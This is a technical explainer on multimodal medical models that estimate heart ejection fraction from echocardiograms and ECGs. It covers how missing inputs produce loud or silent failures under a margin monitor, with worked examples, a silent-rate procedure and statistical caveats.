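# Loud and silent failures when a multimodal model loses an input

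## Models with several inputs, missing inputs and monitors

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that computes its output from more than one kind of input, or modality, such as a photograph and its caption, or an ultrasound video and an electrical recording. Developers build these models because two sources of evidence usually support a better answer than one. They mostly test the models with every modality present, but in use a modality is often missing because a sensor breaks or a clinic doesn't own the scanner. The software then produces an answer from the remaining inputs.

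Some of those answers are wrong, and whether anyone gets a warning matters a good deal for safety. A wrong decision is a loud failure if an automatic check flags it for review, and a silent failure if it passes the check and looks like every other confident answer.

### An ultrasound, an ECG and a line at 40%

Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that each beat pumps out. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram (echo), an ultrasound video of the beating heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin and gives only indirect evidence of how well the heart pumps. But almost any clinic can take an ECG, whereas an echo needs costly equipment and trained people. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) gave both recordings to a model that estimates ejection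 fraction, and applied a rule to refer the patient for heart failure if the estimate is 40% or lower.

The 40% cutoff is a convention and can change. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) now counts any ejection fraction below 50% as reduced, where it used to keep a separate class for 41 to 49%. *Second Universal Definition of Heart Failure* (Walsh, Kober and colleagues, 2026), an international consensus document, moves away from rigid cutoffs altogether. A patient with an ejection fraction of 45% is five points above the old cutoff but five points below the new European one.

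### From two recordings to one number

A neural network can't easily combine a raw video with a raw voltage trace, so each recording first goes through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar recordings get similar embeddings. Bui and colleagues took two existing encoders, left them unchanged, and trained only a small network on their outputs. The embeddings from their echo encoder have 1,024 numbers.

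Fusion is the step that combines the modalities. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) classifies fusion methods in the usual way, by where this step happens. Early fusion joins the raw inputs, or something close to them, before a shared encoder. Late fusion runs a separate model for each modality and combines their outputs at the end. Intermediate fusion, now the dominant approach, mixes the embeddings inside the network.

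Late fusion can be as simple as an average. *Learning from Scarce Labels* (2026) averaged ejection-fraction estimates from two camera angles of the same echo and got a mean error of 6.37 percentage points, against 6.77 for the better angle alone. Two angles are arguably one modality, but the arithmetic is the same. The main model of Bui and colleagues uses intermediate fusion by cross-attention. For each piece of the echo embedding, the network computes how much weight to give each piece of the ECG embedding, and vice versa.

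If a model averages separate estimates from the ECG and the echo, the ECG estimate can still be used when the echo is missing. A model that combines the two inputs through cross-attention has no separate ECG estimate to fall back on.

### How an input goes missing, and what fills the gap

*Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, a 2024 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, lists broken sensors, cost, privacy rules and lost data as common causes of missing inputs. Its most unusual example is NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which needed a software patch to navigate without its inclinometer after the temperature swings on Mars broke it.

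Hospitals lose inputs far more routinely. In the patient records that Bui and colleagues used, 6,324 echo studies belonged to patients who also had an ECG on file, but only 1,678 had one within 24 hours. The missing test can be an inexpensive one. *MedM2T* (2025), a system that predicts in-hospital deaths among other things, used a cohort of 40,167 in which 53.3% of the ECG records were missing.

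The network still expects numbers in the empty slot, and the software has to put something there. Zeros are the crudest choice and a very common one. The average over known cases is the other standard; *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (2024) describes zeros and averages as the baseline in most studies. What's wrong with an average takes one line of mathematics, which Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, spell out. Write *e* for the missing echo, *g* for the ECG and *Y* for the answer. The correct prediction from the ECG alone is

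$$p(Y \mid g) = \int p(Y \mid e, g)\, p(e \mid g)\, de$$

This means averaging the model's predictions over every echo the patient might have had, weighting each by how likely it is given the ECG. Filling in the average echo replaces all these possibilities with one. It ignores what the ECG implies about the echo and discards the uncertainty, so the prediction is as confident as if a real scan had shown an average heart.

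Software can also fill in the missing modality in more elaborate ways, such as copying it from similar past cases or inserting a learned placeholder. *Exploring Missing Modality in Multimodal Egocentric Datasets* (2024) uses a placeholder, a "missing modality token" that is tuned by training on first-person video and stands in for the absent input. A generative model can instead reconstruct a plausible echo from the ECG, but Wu and colleagues report that such generators are resource-intensive and hard to train when the modality is rare in the data. A single reconstruction is also only a point estimate, and it can't contain evidence about the patient that wasn't already in the ECG.

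The network may still give a missing input its usual weight, however well the gap is filled. *CardioFusion-AI* (2026) estimated heart rate from an ECG and an optical pulse sensor. When one signal was missing, designs with fixed weights were off by 5.77 to 7.28 beats per minute, while a model that only ever used the remaining signal was off by about 1.5.

Bui and colleagues replaced the missing input with zeros. On 245 test cases, in a single run, the average error rose from 10.28 points of ejection fraction with both inputs to 18.57 without the echo and 15.13 without the ECG. They also measured how well the model ranks patients, as the chance that it gives a random patient with an ejection fraction at or below 40% a lower estimate than a random patient above 40%. Removing the ECG barely changed this chance (0.766 to 0.750), yet added almost five points of error. The zeros may have shifted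 many estimates up or down without much changing their order. If so, part of the added error comes from the zeros and not from the lost information, and such shifts could change decisions that use a fixed cutoff of 40%.

### Two meanings of "modality dropout"

The literature uses "modality dropout" for both a problem and its remedy. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) uses it for the problem, which the experimenters create by replacing an input with zeros at test time, without retraining the model. Elsewhere it means a training technique in which developers hide whole inputs at random. *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (Korse, Elminshawi and colleagues, 2025) uses it both ways. It's clearer to keep "modality dropout" for the absence of a whole modality when the model is in use,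 and to call the remedy "training with modality dropout".

*When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), a paper on diagnosing truck engines, uses modality dropout, zeroing each input with probability 0.2 during training but always keeping at least one. The technique is named after ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside a network to reduce overfitting and rescales the activations to compensate. According to *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026), modality dropout needs no rescaling because the full input is one of the cases the model was trained on.

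Training with modality dropout can make a large difference when an input is missing. Korse and colleagues extracted one person's voice from a recording of two, using a voice sample and a video of the speaker's lips. In their worst configuration, ordinary training gave an improvement of 14.5 decibels with both aids and 3.3 without the video. Training with modality dropout gave 13.9 and 12.8, so it lost about half a decibel when both aids were present. A system built for the voice sample alone reached 12.9.

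Nguyen and colleagues show why this works. Suppose the placeholder is a value that real data never take, and suppose the hiding during training is independent of the case. Then an ideally trained network's answer to the placeholder is the integral above, the correct prediction from what remains. The same block of zeros therefore plays two very different roles. For a network that met it in training it marks an absence; for any other network it's just a strange echo. The heart model is of the latter sort, since Bui and colleagues trained it on complete data only. (Real absences are also not random. Doctors order an echo because they suspect something, so even a well-trained placeholder may be answering for the wrong mix of patients.)

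A model that has lost an input can also perform worse than a model built without it. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images and then removed the images. In 26 of 27 combinations of design and dataset, the model did worse than one trained on text alone. Bui and colleagues chose not to retrain for much the same reason: a hospital needs to know what happens to the model it already has when an input is missing.

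### Thresholds, margins and confidence

The decision threshold τ is the output value at which the decision changes, here 40%. The margin is the distance between the output f and the threshold, |f − τ|. An estimate of 37% has a margin of 3 points, and an estimate of 55% has a margin of 15.

A confidence score is a number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the predictions are correct, so about nine in ten predictions with a stated confidence of 90% should be correct. The heart model outputs only an ejection fraction, so Bui and colleagues use the margin in place of a confidence score and state that it isn't calibrated.

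The patient at 55% is 15 points from the threshold whether the model has both inputs or only the ECG. With both inputs, the model's average error is about 10 points, so an error of ordinary size doesn't reach the threshold. With only the ECG, the average error is above 18 points, so an ordinary error in the wrong direction crosses it. Moayedikia makes the same complaint about confidence in general, arguing that if it doesn't adjust to a missing input, an operator can't distinguish a reliable prediction from an equally confident one based on fewer inputs.

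### What a monitor has to work with

A monitor is a rule that uses what is observable in use, without the true answer, and flags some cases for review. (Other monitors test whether the whole stream of cases has drifted away from the training data.) The simplest here is a margin monitor, which flags every case whose margin is below some flag width κ. With κ at 5 points, it sends everything between 35% and 45% to a human. A monitor can draw on:

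- the output, and with it the margin and any confidence score;
- the presence mask, a record of which modalities were there, such as "echo 0, ECG 1";
- the outputs of single branches, if the design has them, as Moayedikia's does with a separate output for each modality. A disagreement between branches is informative, but a two-input model that has lost one input has only one branch left, and nothing to compare it with.

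When the model makes a decision, the monitor never has the patient's true ejection fraction. An echocardiogram may provide it later, but the patients the model has just cleared are presumably the least likely to get one. The monitor also lacks the output that the model would have produced with the full input. Developers can compute that output only in testing, where they hide an echocardiogram they have, so testing is the only place where anyone can count the errors that a missing input caused.

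Commercial products may not offer everything on this list. The US FDA (2025) cleared an updated version of a tool that screens ECGs for a left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) of 40% or lower, for use where heart imaging may not be available. The clinician gets one of three results, "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" or "Error", and a hospital can't build a margin monitor from these.

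### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Engineers of dependable computers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to multimodal models. The standard vocabulary dates from 2004 and comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure, for them, is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. If a detecting mechanism notices the loss and issues a warning, the failure is signalled; otherwise it is unsignalled. The mechanism can itself go wrong in two ways, by missing a real failure or by warning of one that never happened, which is a false alarm. Applied to the heart model:

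| | Monitor flags the case | Monitor doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | Loud (signalled) failure | Silent (unsignalled) failure |
| Decision is right | False alarm | Ordinary correct answer |

Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" differently, to mean that the system delivers no service at all. This is often the safe outcome, and engineers design systems to fail this way. A multimodal model's silent failure is close to the opposite, because the model gives a wrong answer on time and in the right format.

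The detectors also differ. In the 2004 scheme, a detecting mechanism checks whether the delivered service is correct. A margin monitor instead measures how far the estimate is from 40, so it catches a wrong referral only if the wrong estimate happens to be near 40.

The older scheme also lets a system signal a degraded mode when it has lost part of its function, without judging whether its output is correct. The heart model could display "no echo, ECG only" beside its estimate, using just the presence mask. The Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool, which is already on the market, does something similar for one of its inputs. It takes an ECG plus heart sounds "when available" and, according to the FDA file reproduced by Innolitics, displays "Poor ECG Signal" instead of a verdict when the ECG is bad.

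## How the split between loud and silent failures is computed

A hospital that uses the model sees the monitor's flags, but no case is marked as a silent failure. Developers have to count silent failures offline, using complete records that include the true ejection fraction.

Bui and colleagues turned this offline count into a fixed procedure in August 2026 and released code for it. The procedure works with any model that can make a prediction from a subset of its modalities while the others are masked, regardless of the model's internals. The researchers consider this the main advantage because developers replace medical encoders every few months and can run the same test on each new one.

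### The procedure

Let y be the patient's true ejection fraction, M the full set of modalities (here echo and ECG), and f(S) the model's estimate of y when only the modalities in S are present. The patient should be referred if y ≤ τ, where τ = 40, and the model refers the patient if f(S) ≤ τ.

1. Train the model once, on cases that have every modality, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Take complete cases that the model has never seen and run it on each of them twice, once with everything present and once with a modality m masked. This gives f(M) and f(M∖{m}) for the same patient.
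3. Label each prediction. It is *correct* if the decision is right and the estimate lies within δ points of y, *imprecise* if the decision is right but the estimate misses y by more than δ, and *critical* if the decision is wrong.
4. Keep the induced failures, which are the cases where the decision was right with all modalities and is wrong without m.
5. Call an induced failure silent if the margin of the masked prediction is at least κ, and loud if the margin is smaller.

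With I for the set of induced failures from step 4, the silent rate for modality m is

$$\text{silent rate}_m = \frac{\#\{\, i \in I : |f_i(M \setminus \{m\}) - \tau| \ge \kappa \,\}}{\# I}$$

The labels in step 3 depend first on whether the error changes the referral decision, and only then on its size. If a patient's true ejection fraction is 70% and the model estimates 45%, the prediction is off by 25 points but is labelled only imprecise. An estimate of 41% for a true value of 39% is labelled critical, although it is off by just 2 points. Bui and colleagues chose this rule because a change in the referral is what affects the patient, and an average error doesn't isolate those changes. The tolerance δ separates correct from imprecise predictions and doesn't affect the silent rate.

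A little arithmetic shows what a silent failure requires. In an induced failure, the two predictions lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the distance between them is the sum of their margins:

$$|f(M \setminus \{m\}) - f(M)| = |f(M \setminus \{m\}) - \tau| + |f(M) - \tau|$$

If the failure is silent, the first term on the right is at least κ, so removing the input moved the estimate by at least κ. The true value is on the other side of the threshold from the wrong estimate, so the error is also at least κ.

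A loud failure can be a very large error. Suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 15% and the model, without the echo, estimates 42%. The error is 27 points and the patient is seriously ill, but the estimate is only 2 points from the threshold, so a margin monitor with κ = 5 flags it.

### Six patients

The following patients are invented. All numbers are ejection fractions in percent, except the margins, which are in points.

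| Patient | True value | With both inputs | Without the echo | Margin without the echo | Effect of removing the echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 33 | 52 | 12 | Right decision becomes wrong |
| B | 36 | 38 | 43 | 3 | Right decision becomes wrong |
| C | 58 | 55 | 50 | 10 | Decision stays right |
| D | 38 | 44 | 47 | 7 | Decision was already wrong |
| E | 45 | 47 | 38 | 2 | Right decision becomes wrong |
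| F | 35 | 37 | 46 | 6 | Right decision becomes wrong |

The average error rises from 3.0 points with both inputs to 10.7 without the echo. If δ is 5, the model makes five correct predictions and one critical one (D) with both inputs, but five critical predictions and one imprecise one (C) without the echo.

Four of the critical predictions (A, B, E and F) are induced failures. With κ = 5, the monitor flags B and E, whose estimates of 43% and 38% are close to 40%. It doesn't flag A or F, so two of the four induced failures are silent and the silent rate is 50%. The monitor flags two of the six patients in total.

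With κ = 8, the monitor also flags D and F, bringing the total to four of the six patients. Only A is still a silent failure, so the silent rate falls to 25%.

Patient D has a true ejection fraction of 38% and should get a referral. The model misses this with both inputs, and again without the echo, when it predicts 47%. With κ = 5, nobody gets a warning. The outcome is as bad for D as for F, but D isn't counted in the silent rate because removing the echo didn't cause the mistake.

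The silent rate combines two kinds of induced failure, needless referrals and missed ones. The model refers patient E needlessly, but sends A, B and F home although they have reduced ejection fractions. Bui and colleagues count both kinds of mistake as critical. A needless referral leads to an unnecessary echocardiogram and some worry, while a missed one can leave heart failure untreated, so it would make sense to report a silent rate for each. In this example, with κ = 5, two of the three missed referrals are silent and the one needless referral is loud.

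### What the rate depends on

Between κ = 5 and κ = 8 the model and its mistakes stayed the same. The silent rate halved because the monitor sent twice as many patients to a human. With κ = 13 it would send all six, and the silent rate would be zero. So a silent rate doesn't mean much unless the number of alarms stands next to it. (The example is also too favourable to the monitor, since it contains no false alarms.)

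Bui and colleagues give no value for κ or δ in their paper. Their example call passes neither, so the code presumably has defaults for both. Without these values, their silent rates are hard to interpret, because a rate of 0.31 describes a very different model when κ is 3 points than when it is 10.

One sensible way to choose κ is by workload. If a clinic can review one patient in five, developers can set κ so that a fifth of the estimates fall within κ of the threshold. They should use the predictions made without the echo, because the monitor will be applied to those, and their spread may be quite different from the spread with both inputs. For example, if the model's ECG-only estimates bunch around 50%, a κ of 5 that flagged a reasonable number of patients with both inputs might flag almost nobody. For the same reason, it's fairer to compare two models at an equal number of alarms than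 at an equal κ.

The denominator matters about as much as κ. The same six patients give very different figures, depending on what one divides by:

| Question | κ = 5 | κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the induced failures does the monitor miss? (the silent rate) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| What share of all wrong decisions does it miss? | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| What share of all patients get a wrong decision and no flag? | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
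| What share of the unflagged decisions are wrong? | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

The silent rate is the right figure for studying the effect of a missing input, because it leaves out mistakes that the model makes anyway. A doctor reading an unflagged result needs the last row instead. With κ = 5, three of the four unflagged results are wrong, which the doctor couldn't infer from a silent rate of 50%.

Because the count excludes mistakes the model already makes with all its inputs, a poor model has fewer correct decisions that can become induced failures. A model that is always wrong has no induced failures, so its silent rate is undefined.

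The silent rate is a share of induced failures, so it can fall while the number of silent failures rises. Suppose a model has 20 induced failures without the echo, 10 of them silent, and after an update it has 60, 18 of them silent. The silent rate falls from 50% to 30%, but eight more patients have a wrong result that nobody checks.

Removing an input can also turn a wrong decision into a right one, by luck or because the input was misleading. The procedure doesn't count these cases. It counts only induced failures, patient by patient. If removing the ECG makes 30 right decisions wrong and 25 wrong decisions right, 30 patients have a new mistake in their record, but comparing the two accuracies would show a net increase of only 5 wrong decisions.

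### Results on synthetic data

Besides the loud and silent counts, the code estimates how much each modality matters. It computes the rise in mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the error) when modality m goes missing:

$$\Delta_m = \mathrm{MAE}(f(M \setminus \{m\})) - \mathrm{MAE}(f(M))$$

It also assigns each case to the modality whose removal hurts that case most. These assignments can't be checked for real patients, because nobody knows which recording carried the information about a given heart. Bui and colleagues therefore tested the code on synthetic data for which they had set the correct answer beforehand. Their artificial echo embeddings contained strong information about the ejection fraction and their ECG embeddings weak information, except in about 18% of cases, where the echo was useless and only the ECG could help. They trained a ridge regression, a simple linear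 model, on both inputs, then masked one input at a time, and repeated this with 12 random seeds.

| | Echo removed | ECG removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean absolute error, in points | 5.5 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 0.5 |
| Silent rate | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |

The echo mattered more in all 12 runs, as it should have, and ranked higher in 67% of individual cases. That is below the roughly 82% of cases in which it was the better source by design, presumably because a weak input sometimes lands near the truth by chance. Rankings for single patients are therefore noisy even when the overall ranking is clear.

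The silent rates were practically equal, and which was higher changed from run to run. Bui and colleagues infer that the value of a modality and the visibility of its loss are separate properties, so the most valuable modality isn't necessarily the most dangerous one to lose. The claim that the two properties are separate is well supported, at least for their synthetic data. A threefold difference in added error came with almost no difference in silent rate, so the first row of the table doesn't predict the second.

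Equal rates don't mean that the two inputs are equally dangerous to lose, however. Removing the echo adds three times as much error as removing the ECG, and it very likely induces more failures. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the echo induced 40 failures and removing the ECG induced 12. The rates in the table would then give about 12 silent failures for the echo and 4 for the ECG, and the echo would be the more dangerous input to lose because its removal would cause more failures of every kind. Comparing the danger therefore requires the number of induced failures as well as the rate.

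These tests show that the code finds a structure its developers planted. Bui and colleagues call the validation circular by construction and say it confirms that the code works mechanically, not that either test is clinically superior. The figure of about 0.3 calls for the same caution because it comes from artificial embeddings and a linear model, with a κ that the paper doesn't state. There's no reason to expect a similar rate from a cross-attention model on data from real hearts.

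### Why two modalities are too few for attribution

With only an echo and an ECG, removing one is the same as using the other alone. Asking which removal hurts a patient's prediction more is therefore the same as asking which input does worse alone, and the answer can't show how the inputs work together. Bui and colleagues call attribution with two modalities partly degenerate for this reason. The loud and silent counts don't have this problem because they compare each masked prediction with a threshold, not with another modality.

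They therefore added a third synthetic input, a set of simulated laboratory values, and computed the mean absolute error on 225 test cases for each input alone and for each pair.

| Inputs present | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|
| Echo | 9.7 |
| ECG | 12.9 |
| Laboratory values | 13.4 |
| Echo with either other input | about 8.3 |
| ECG and laboratory values | 11.3 |

The ECG and the laboratory values together do worse than the echo alone, so they can't replace it. Removing the echo from the full set adds 3.8 points of error, removing the ECG adds 0.9 and removing the laboratory values adds 0.7. The echo ranked first in 125 of the individual cases, the ECG in 56 and the laboratory values in 44.

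The table also shows that an input's value depends on which other inputs the model has. Adding the ECG lowers the error by 2.1 points when the model has only the laboratory values, by about 1.4 when it has only the echo, and by 0.9 when it has both. Evidently, the other inputs provide some of the same information as the ECG. A hospital that often lacks two inputs at once would therefore need to test the model with both missing, because it can't add up the results of removing one at a time.

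### Results on 245 real cases

Bui and colleagues have so far reported only averages for real recordings. The mean error rises from 10.28 points to 18.57 without the echo and to 15.13 without the ECG. The AUROC, which is the chance of correctly ranking two patients from opposite sides of the cutoff (0.5 is guessing), falls from 0.766 to 0.693 without the echo and to 0.750 without the ECG.

The echo is again the more valuable input on both measures. But the results don't include the silent rate on real patients, which is the figure the whole procedure is meant to produce. In the August 2026 paper, Bui and colleagues describe the real-data run as an integration test, a check that the software works from end to end. They had not yet exported the predictions for individual patients, which are needed for both the labels and the loud and silent counts. They say that the export needs little computing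 and that a more thorough rerun is in progress.

The averages can't replace the missing rate. For a patient with a true ejection fraction of 58%, estimates of 76% and 40% are both off by 18 points, but only the 40% estimate leads to a wrong decision, and that failure is loud. An estimate of 52% for a patient whose true value is 34% is also off by 18 points, but it is a silent failure for any κ up to 12. An average error of 18.57 could come mostly from any of these three kinds of error. The AUROC doesn't help much either, because it depends only on the order of the estimates.

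Even when the individual predictions are available, 245 test cases are too few to estimate the silent rate precisely. Suppose removing the echo causes 30 induced failures and 9 of them are silent. The silent rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. Bui and colleagues also plan to break down their results by sex, age band and race, but each group would have only a few induced failures, so its silent rate would be close to meaningless. The planned rerun uses cross-validation, in which every patient serves as a test case once while the model trains on the others. If it covers the whole cohort of 1,208 studies, it will have about five times as many test cases.

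The model is also not very accurate with both inputs, which makes patients like D more common. *EchoJEPA* (2026), the paper that introduced the echo encoder, reports an average error of 5.97 points on patients in Toronto, against 10.28 here. The two cohorts aren't comparable, and Bui and colleagues used a single video clip from each echo study where the Toronto evaluation combined several views. Still, a model that is off by 10 points on average must get a fair number of referrals wrong with nothing missing, and the silent rate leaves all of these out. (The encoder's developers also pretrained it on the database that supplies the test cases, although without ejection fractions. It may do slightly worse on patients from another hospital.)

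The AUROC of 0.693 without the echo is far below what an ECG can achieve. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis, pooled five studies of models built for the ECG alone, with 101,875 patients in total, and found an area under the curve of 0.89 for detecting a low ejection fraction. The patients differed, and some of the studies used a cutoff of 50%, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a hospital without an echo should consider switching to an ECG model. The silent rate of the two-input model would then matter only where nobody switches.

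More data may be available for part of the question. An induced failure can only be counted for a patient with an echo video, because the prediction with both inputs requires one. But counting all the wrong, unflagged decisions the model makes without the echo requires only an ECG and a measured ejection fraction for each patient. Bui and colleagues started from 7,243 studies with videos. The latest release of *MIMIC-IV-Echo*, the same database, has written measurements from 206,488 studies of 91,372 patients. Not all of these include an ejection fraction or have an ECG from around the same time, but the number of usable cases is probably far above 245. Such a count would include patients like D and answer the question in the second row of the denominator table.

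### Hidden inputs and inputs that never existed

Every patient in the test had an echocardiogram, which the software then hid. In real use, the echo is missing because nobody performed one, and those patients may be quite different. Bui and colleagues kept only studies made during a hospital admission, so all the test patients were inpatients, and all had an ECG within 24 hours of the echo. The motivating setting is a clinic with an ECG machine but no ultrasound scanner, where most patients are presumably much healthier.

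This is hard to avoid because the true ejection fraction comes from the echocardiogram. Without one, there's nothing to compare the model's estimate with.

Records from the same hospital suggest that patients with complete data are unusual. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, studied 20,000 patients and four kinds of record: structured data (such as laboratory results), chest X-rays, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Only 1,293 patients had all four. Of these, 20.7% were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others, and 7.1% went to intensive care within 90 days of discharge, compared with 3.2%. Some of the difference may come from how the database was built, since its X-rays cover only certain years and only patients who came through the emergency department. The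 study didn't include echocardiograms, but doctors order those for a reason too, so the pattern probably holds for them as well.

The silent rate could be higher or lower in the clinic than in the hospital. Clinic patients are healthier, so the model has fewer cases of heart failure to miss, and needless referrals would make up a larger share of the induced failures. The silent rate would be lower in the clinic if the predictions behind those referrals tend to be close to 40%, and higher if they tend to be far below it. It's impossible to tell which without the individual predictions.

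*Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* provides some evidence that the choice of patients matters less than one might fear. It used ECGs from the same Boston hospital to predict leaking heart valves. Its researchers suspected that doctors there had selected patients for an echo on clinical grounds, but the model performed well whether or not a patient had an echo at the start. This is mildly reassuring about ECG models in general, but it provides little evidence about a model that expects an echo and receives zeros.

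Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) use an artificial example in *ICYM2I* to show how misleading complete cases can be. They generated two random bits and defined the answer as 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither bit alone contains any information about the answer, so a model that sees only the second bit has an AUROC of about 0.5. Then they deleted the second bit and the answer in 80% of the cases where the first bit was 1, but in only 20% of those where it was 0. The first bit was therefore 0 in most of the remaining complete cases, so the answer usually equaled the second bit. On these cases, the model with only the second bit reached an AUROC of 0.80, purely because of which cases were left.

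To correct for this, they weight each complete case by one divided by its probability of being complete. If only one in ten patients of a certain kind has both tests, each patient who has both counts ten times. In the example with the bits, the weighting brought the AUROC back to 0.49.

The same weights would work for the silent rate. Take the four induced failures among the six patients, with κ = 5. Suppose half of all patients like A, B and E get both tests, but only one in ten patients like F. Then A, B and E count twice each and F counts ten times. The silent failures, A and F, have 12 of the total weight of 16, so the silent rate rises from 50% to 75% although no prediction changes.

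Weighting has two requirements, and a clinic without a scanner may well violate both. First, the chance of having both tests must depend only on things in the record. If a doctor ordered an echo because the patient looked breathless and nobody wrote this down, the weights will be wrong, and Choi and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this from the data. Second, every kind of patient must have some chance of having both tests. If the hospital's records include nobody like the people who visit a rural clinic, there are no patients who can be given a larger weight to represent them.

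A related approach hides inputs in a realistic pattern. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) hid medication records, laboratory values, notes and vital signs with higher probability for younger and less ill patients. With 30% of the data missing overall, two existing methods, GRAPE and MUSE, did worse in the groups that had lost the most, which an average over all patients would have obscured. The procedure of Bui and colleagues already removes the echo once for every test patient, so removing it more often for certain groups would amount to giving those groups more weight.

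Simulated removal has an advantage over real absences because it compares decisions for the same patient with and without an input. Liang and colleagues report results by the kinds of record patients actually had, and their model predicted readmission less well for patients with structured data and a discharge summary (AUROC 0.665) than for patients with structured data alone (0.723). This is probably because the two groups contained different patients, some of them harder to predict, rather than because the summaries made the predictions worse. When the software hides the echo, the patient stays the same, so any change in the decision must come from the missing input and whatever the software put in its place.

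Bui and colleagues could make their test more like clinical practice without collecting new data. Their code has an option to accept an ECG recorded anywhere from 30 days before the echo to 24 hours after it, which resembles screening, where the inexpensive test comes first. Every patient would still have had an echo, but more of the ECGs would date from before anyone had decided that the patient needed one.

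## Why a missing input can move a prediction far from the threshold

A failure is silent only if the missing input moves the estimate across the threshold and at least κ points past it. This can happen because, when evidence is weak, estimates drift towards the value for the average patient, which may be far from the threshold. A margin monitor flags only estimates near the threshold, so it would miss any that end up far from it. Crude ways of filling in the missing input can add further errors by shifting every estimate in the same direction or by giving the network numbers unlike anything in its training data.

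### Shrinkage to the average

An invented example shows how far a prediction can drift. Suppose ejection fraction is normally distributed with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12 points. Suppose also that the echo is missing and that the ECG is summarized by a single number x, which has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with ejection fraction.

The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean ejection fraction of all patients who share the same x:

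$$E[Y \mid x] = 55 + 0.5 \cdot 12 \cdot x = 55 + 6x$$

The true values scatter around this prediction with a residual standard deviation of 12 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 10.4 points.

Now take the patients whose true ejection fraction is 30%. They are 25 points, or 2.08 standard deviations, below the mean. Since the correlation is 0.5, their x is on average only half as far down, at −1.04, and it varies with a standard deviation of 0.87. Their predictions therefore average 48.75 and have a standard deviation of 5.2. With the threshold at 40 and κ = 5:

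- about 76% of them get a prediction of 45 or more, which is a silent failure;
- about 19% get a prediction between 40 and 45, which is a loud failure;
- about 5% get a prediction of 40 or less and are still referred.

The result depends heavily on how good the remaining input is. This is what happens to the same patients at other correlations:

| Correlation of the remaining input with ejection fraction | Silent failure | Loud failure | Still referred |
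|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 1% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 12% | 87% |

If the correlation is zero, the model predicts 55 for everyone, so every missed patient is a silent failure with a margin of 15 points.

No other predictor based on x has a smaller average squared error, and patients with a prediction of 48.75 do have an average ejection fraction of 48.75, though few of them are at 30. The problem is that doctors chose the 40% cutoff for measured ejection fractions, which have a standard deviation of 12 here, while the predictions have a standard deviation of only 6. About 10.6% of these patients have an ejection fraction of 40 or less, but only 0.6% of the predictions are that low. So even the best possible predictor fails silently when the threshold is far from the average. Moving the cutoff for ECG-only predictions to 47.5 would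 refer about as many patients as have an ejection fraction of 40 or less, and would catch about 40% of those at 30, but roughly two thirds of the referrals would be unnecessary.

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) attributes it to minimising squared error, which makes predictions too high for small outcomes and too low for large ones. Noise in the inputs strengthens the effect. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), a model whose inputs are almost pure noise predicts the mean for every case, and people sometimes wrongly blame a shortage of extreme training examples. If that's right, collecting more records of the same kind won't fix the problem.

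Failures become loud when the threshold is close to the average. If the threshold were 55 and everything else stayed the same, about 60% of all predictions would fall within five points of it. To compare the two thresholds across the whole population, we assume the echo would have given the true value exactly, so every wrong decision without it is an induced failure.

| | Threshold at 40 | Threshold at 55 |
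|---|---|---|
| Patients with a wrong decision | 10% | 33% |
| Silent rate (κ = 5) | 82% | 27% |
| Patients with a silent failure | 8.6% | 8.9% |

The silent rate falls by two thirds, but the number of silent failures hardly changes. The higher threshold mostly adds loud ones.

Shrinkage can add only a limited amount of error. Predicting 55 for everyone would give an average error of about 9.6 points in this population. The heart model of Bui and colleagues was off by 18.57 points without the echo. A constant guess at the mean would do that badly only if ejection fractions had a standard deviation of about 23 points (assuming they are roughly normal), which is implausible. So something other than lost information is very probably adding to the heart model's error.

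### A shift in every prediction

One candidate is the zeros themselves. Add an echo to the invented example, in the form of a single number e with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It has a correlation of 0.9 with ejection fraction, and it is related to the ECG only through ejection fraction. The best linear model with both inputs is then roughly

$$f = 55 + 10.2\,e + 1.4\,x$$

The ECG gets a small weight because the echo already provides most of the same information.

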